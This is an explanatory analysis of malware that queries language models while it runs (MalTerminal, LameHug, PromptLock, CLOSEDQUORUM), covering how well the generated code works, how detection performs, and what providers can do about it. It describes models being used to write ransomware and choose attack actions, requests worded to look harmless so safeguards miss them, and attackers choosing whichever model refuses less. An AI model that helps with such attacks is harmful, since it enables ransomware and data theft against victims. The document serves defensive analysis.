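A prompt does not always show how the malware will behave. In an analysis that predates its August 2026 study, Unit 42 described a program that sends GPT-4 information about the computer and installs further malware only if GPT-4 judges that it is safe to proceed. Malware authors usually write such checks as lists of things to avoid, which an analyst can read. From this prompt, an analyst can tell that the program is trying to avoid detection, but not exactly what will stop it. Relying on GPT-4 also has a drawback for the attacker. In one attempt recorded in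 the program's log, GPT-4 answered no because it had received too little information.

Unit 42 analysed a second program, a data stealer that requests the names of techniques for avoiding detection from GPT-3.5-Turbo. It writes the names in a log but never uses the techniques, so the calls only make the program easier to notice.

### Does the generated code work?

MalTerminal also depends on GPT-4 writing code that works. In *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), the security company Netskope tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models had to write Python scripts that detect whether they are running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind analysts use to study malware. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

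| Where the script ran | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine (VMware) | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Cloud desktop (Amazon) | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

GPT-4 did no better overall than the older model, passing 31 times out of 60 compared with 32. The high scores on a physical computer mean little, because a script that always returned "not virtual" would pass every time there but fail everywhere else.

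In early tests on the cloud desktop, GPT-5 passed 18 times out of 20, compared with 3 for GPT-4. It was also harder to misuse. When the researchers requested code for an attack technique, GPT-5 supplied a safer version that did not do what they wanted. An operator who can't program, the sort of person MalTerminal's menu would suit, might not notice the difference until the program failed.

Netskope's detection task is quite different from writing ransomware or a reverse shell, so its scores don't measure how often MalTerminal would succeed. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It describes the New York University prototype that became known as PromptLock, built with two open-weight OpenAI models, which anyone can download and run. The prototype's code for stealing files succeeded in 65% of runs, its code for encrypting them in 85%, and its code for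 destroying them in 95%.

Even code that ran was sometimes wrong. The smaller model's encryption code ran successfully eight times but followed the specified method only once. A criminal could allow for most of the errors when decrypting the files, but in rare cases an error could weaken the encryption or make the files impossible to recover. A gang that cannot restore files will struggle to persuade victims to pay.

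PromptLock sends further requests to the model to check its code and correct failures. No published account of MalTerminal mentions such a check. Hortea and colleagues also tested and corrected their programs automatically, and obtained working ones from Claude Opus 4.6 for 41 to 73 US cents each. Unreliable code is therefore a much smaller obstacle for attackers in 2026 than when GPT-4 was new.

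### LameHug, PromptLock and CLOSEDQUORUM

Later programs avoid some of MalTerminal's weaknesses, usually by accepting others.

| Program | Model | What the model does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4, through OpenAI | Writes ransomware or a reverse shell at the operator's request | None |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | Writes commands for collecting data | Emails to Ukrainian government bodies, July 2025 |
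| PromptLock | OpenAI's gpt-oss, on the researchers' server | Chooses files and a form of attack, then writes the code and ransom note | Laboratory only |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Chooses the next action from a fixed menu | None confirmed |

LameHug is the only one of the four with known targets. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state service that includes CERT-UA, reports that the emails came from a compromised account and appeared to be from a ministry official. CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with "moderate confidence". MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists APT28 as a user of LameHug without that qualification.

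LameHug does not need an operator to choose from a menu, and it does not depend on any single key. Simonovich estimates that it used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, close to Wüest's count of its keys. Fishbein, relying on Splunk, writes that nobody had observed a key in the malware, but Simonovich analysed the samples directly.

The spare tokens don't help much once Hugging Face has a copy of the file, because the company can cancel them all. Blocking Hugging Face would also stop LameHug from getting commands, and its prompts remain in the file. Simonovich thinks APT28 was testing the idea, because the code is simple and makes little attempt to hide its use of AI. The prompts never change, so the attackers could have stored ready-made commands instead and lost little except some variation in the commands.

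PromptLock doesn't use a commercial provider, so there is no key to cancel. In the experiments, its model ran on a separate server with two powerful graphics processors, although Fishbein describes it as running on the infected computer. A criminal who also used a separate server would escape OpenAI's control but give defenders a server to block. PromptLock also still contains its prompts.

One PromptLock test raises a problem for software that detects malware by its behaviour. Raz and colleagues monitored a run in which the program encrypted nine files, and saw none of the heavy disk activity that often reveals ransomware. They suggest watching access to sensitive files, planting decoy files and controlling connections to model providers. Disk activity was low mainly because the program encrypted so few files, which an attacker could do without a model. The researchers ran the test in a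 sandbox and did not test a commercial security product.

CLOSEDQUORUM queries its four models in turn and takes the action that most of them choose. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's answer decides a tie. The options include stealing data, hiding code inside another program and keeping the malware running. A fourth option, "move", did nothing in the copy that Talos analysed. If every model refuses or fails to answer, the program waits and tries again.

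Unlike MalTerminal, CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't need an operator or depend on a single provider. It still needs working keys for commercial services. Its data-theft functions are already in the file, so the argument that signatures have nothing to match is weaker for CLOSEDQUORUM than for MalTerminal.

Using four providers also makes the traffic more unusual. Talos notes that many legitimate programs contact one of these services, but far fewer contact several while reading the part of Windows that holds login credentials. Fetterman linked the developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums, which makes criminal intent more likely than in MalTerminal's case. Even so, Decipher quotes him as saying that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations".

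### Unit 42's study of 405 samples

Unit 42's August 2026 study offers the best evidence that existing defences are enough. Of the 405 samples, 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's software raised an alert for all 12. It used the same methods as for other malware, such as running files in a sandbox, watching what programs do and checking for suspicious digital signatures. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware, but not how the malware behaves.

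The 12 files belong to five families:

- FunkSec, the ransomware that a model probably helped to write (the text counts seven variants, but the list of files has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12)
- Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations
- Oyster, which gives attackers access to a computer and arrived in a fake Dropbox installer
- Rhadamanthys, a data stealer delivered in an attack that involved AI
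- a file posing as part of the antivirus product 360 Total Security, which attackers distributed alongside AI-branded lures

None of these is known to have called a model at run time, so the study shows that existing methods can catch malware with some connection to AI, but not that they have caught a program like MalTerminal on a customer's computer. Unit 42's collection rules were broad enough to include cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name.

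The search would also have missed newly generated code. Unit 42 looked for the 405 files by their hashes, which are calculated from a file's exact contents, so any new ransomware GPT-4 wrote for an attack would not have matched. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, just before CERT-UA discovered LameHug.

A perfect score on 12 files is less impressive when eight of them are variants of one program, because that leaves only five malware families to catch. A product that misses one family in five would still catch all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

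Unit 42's parent company sells the software that caught the files, so it has an interest in reporting that the software works. It has less to gain from finding that most AI malware never reaches customers, which makes that result easier to trust. Companies that stress the danger also have products to sell. Simonovich, for example, writes that LameHug requires new methods of behavioural analysis, and recommends several of his employer's products in the same article.

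The small number of relevant cases may reflect how rare this malware is. TechSpot reports that, about a year after LameHug appeared, Fetterman could identify only about nine named families of malware that used AI, including research demonstrations. CAIRN has since helped him find about 20 more examples.

### What model providers can do

Companies that run models can cancel keys, suspend accounts and train their models to refuse harmful requests. They can also see activity that no single victim can. Every copy of MalTerminal contains the same prompts, so once researchers had reported them, OpenAI could have searched for other accounts sending the same text. Fishbein notes that investigators can follow the payments for an account, which makes up for some of the evidence they lose when an attacker has no server of their own.

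Providers cannot catch everything this way, because a single request may look harmless. Raz and colleagues worded PromptLock's requests to look legitimate and never gave the model the whole plan.

Providers have much less power over a model that the attacker runs, because they have no key to cancel and no record of the requests. Raz and colleagues used open-weight models partly because a commercial provider might have suspended their account. LameHug's model is also open-weight, so its operators could have set up their own copy if Hugging Face had shut them out.

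A downloaded model may still refuse requests. The larger of PromptLock's two models often declined to write code for reading sensitive files, and succeeded in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of computer. The smaller model succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. An attacker can choose whichever model refuses less, and the model's developer cannot add safeguards to a copy already downloaded.

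Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. The smaller PromptLock model takes up about 14 gigabytes, far too much to hide in an email attachment. In its earlier analysis, Unit 42 knew of no real attack in which a model on the victim's own computer directed the malware. Hortea, Romano and colleagues tested seven much smaller models in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026). With the most favourable instructions, the largest almost always produced at least one working program in five attempts. The researchers judged even these models too demanding for widespread use in malware, but they expect the obstacle to shrink as small models improve.
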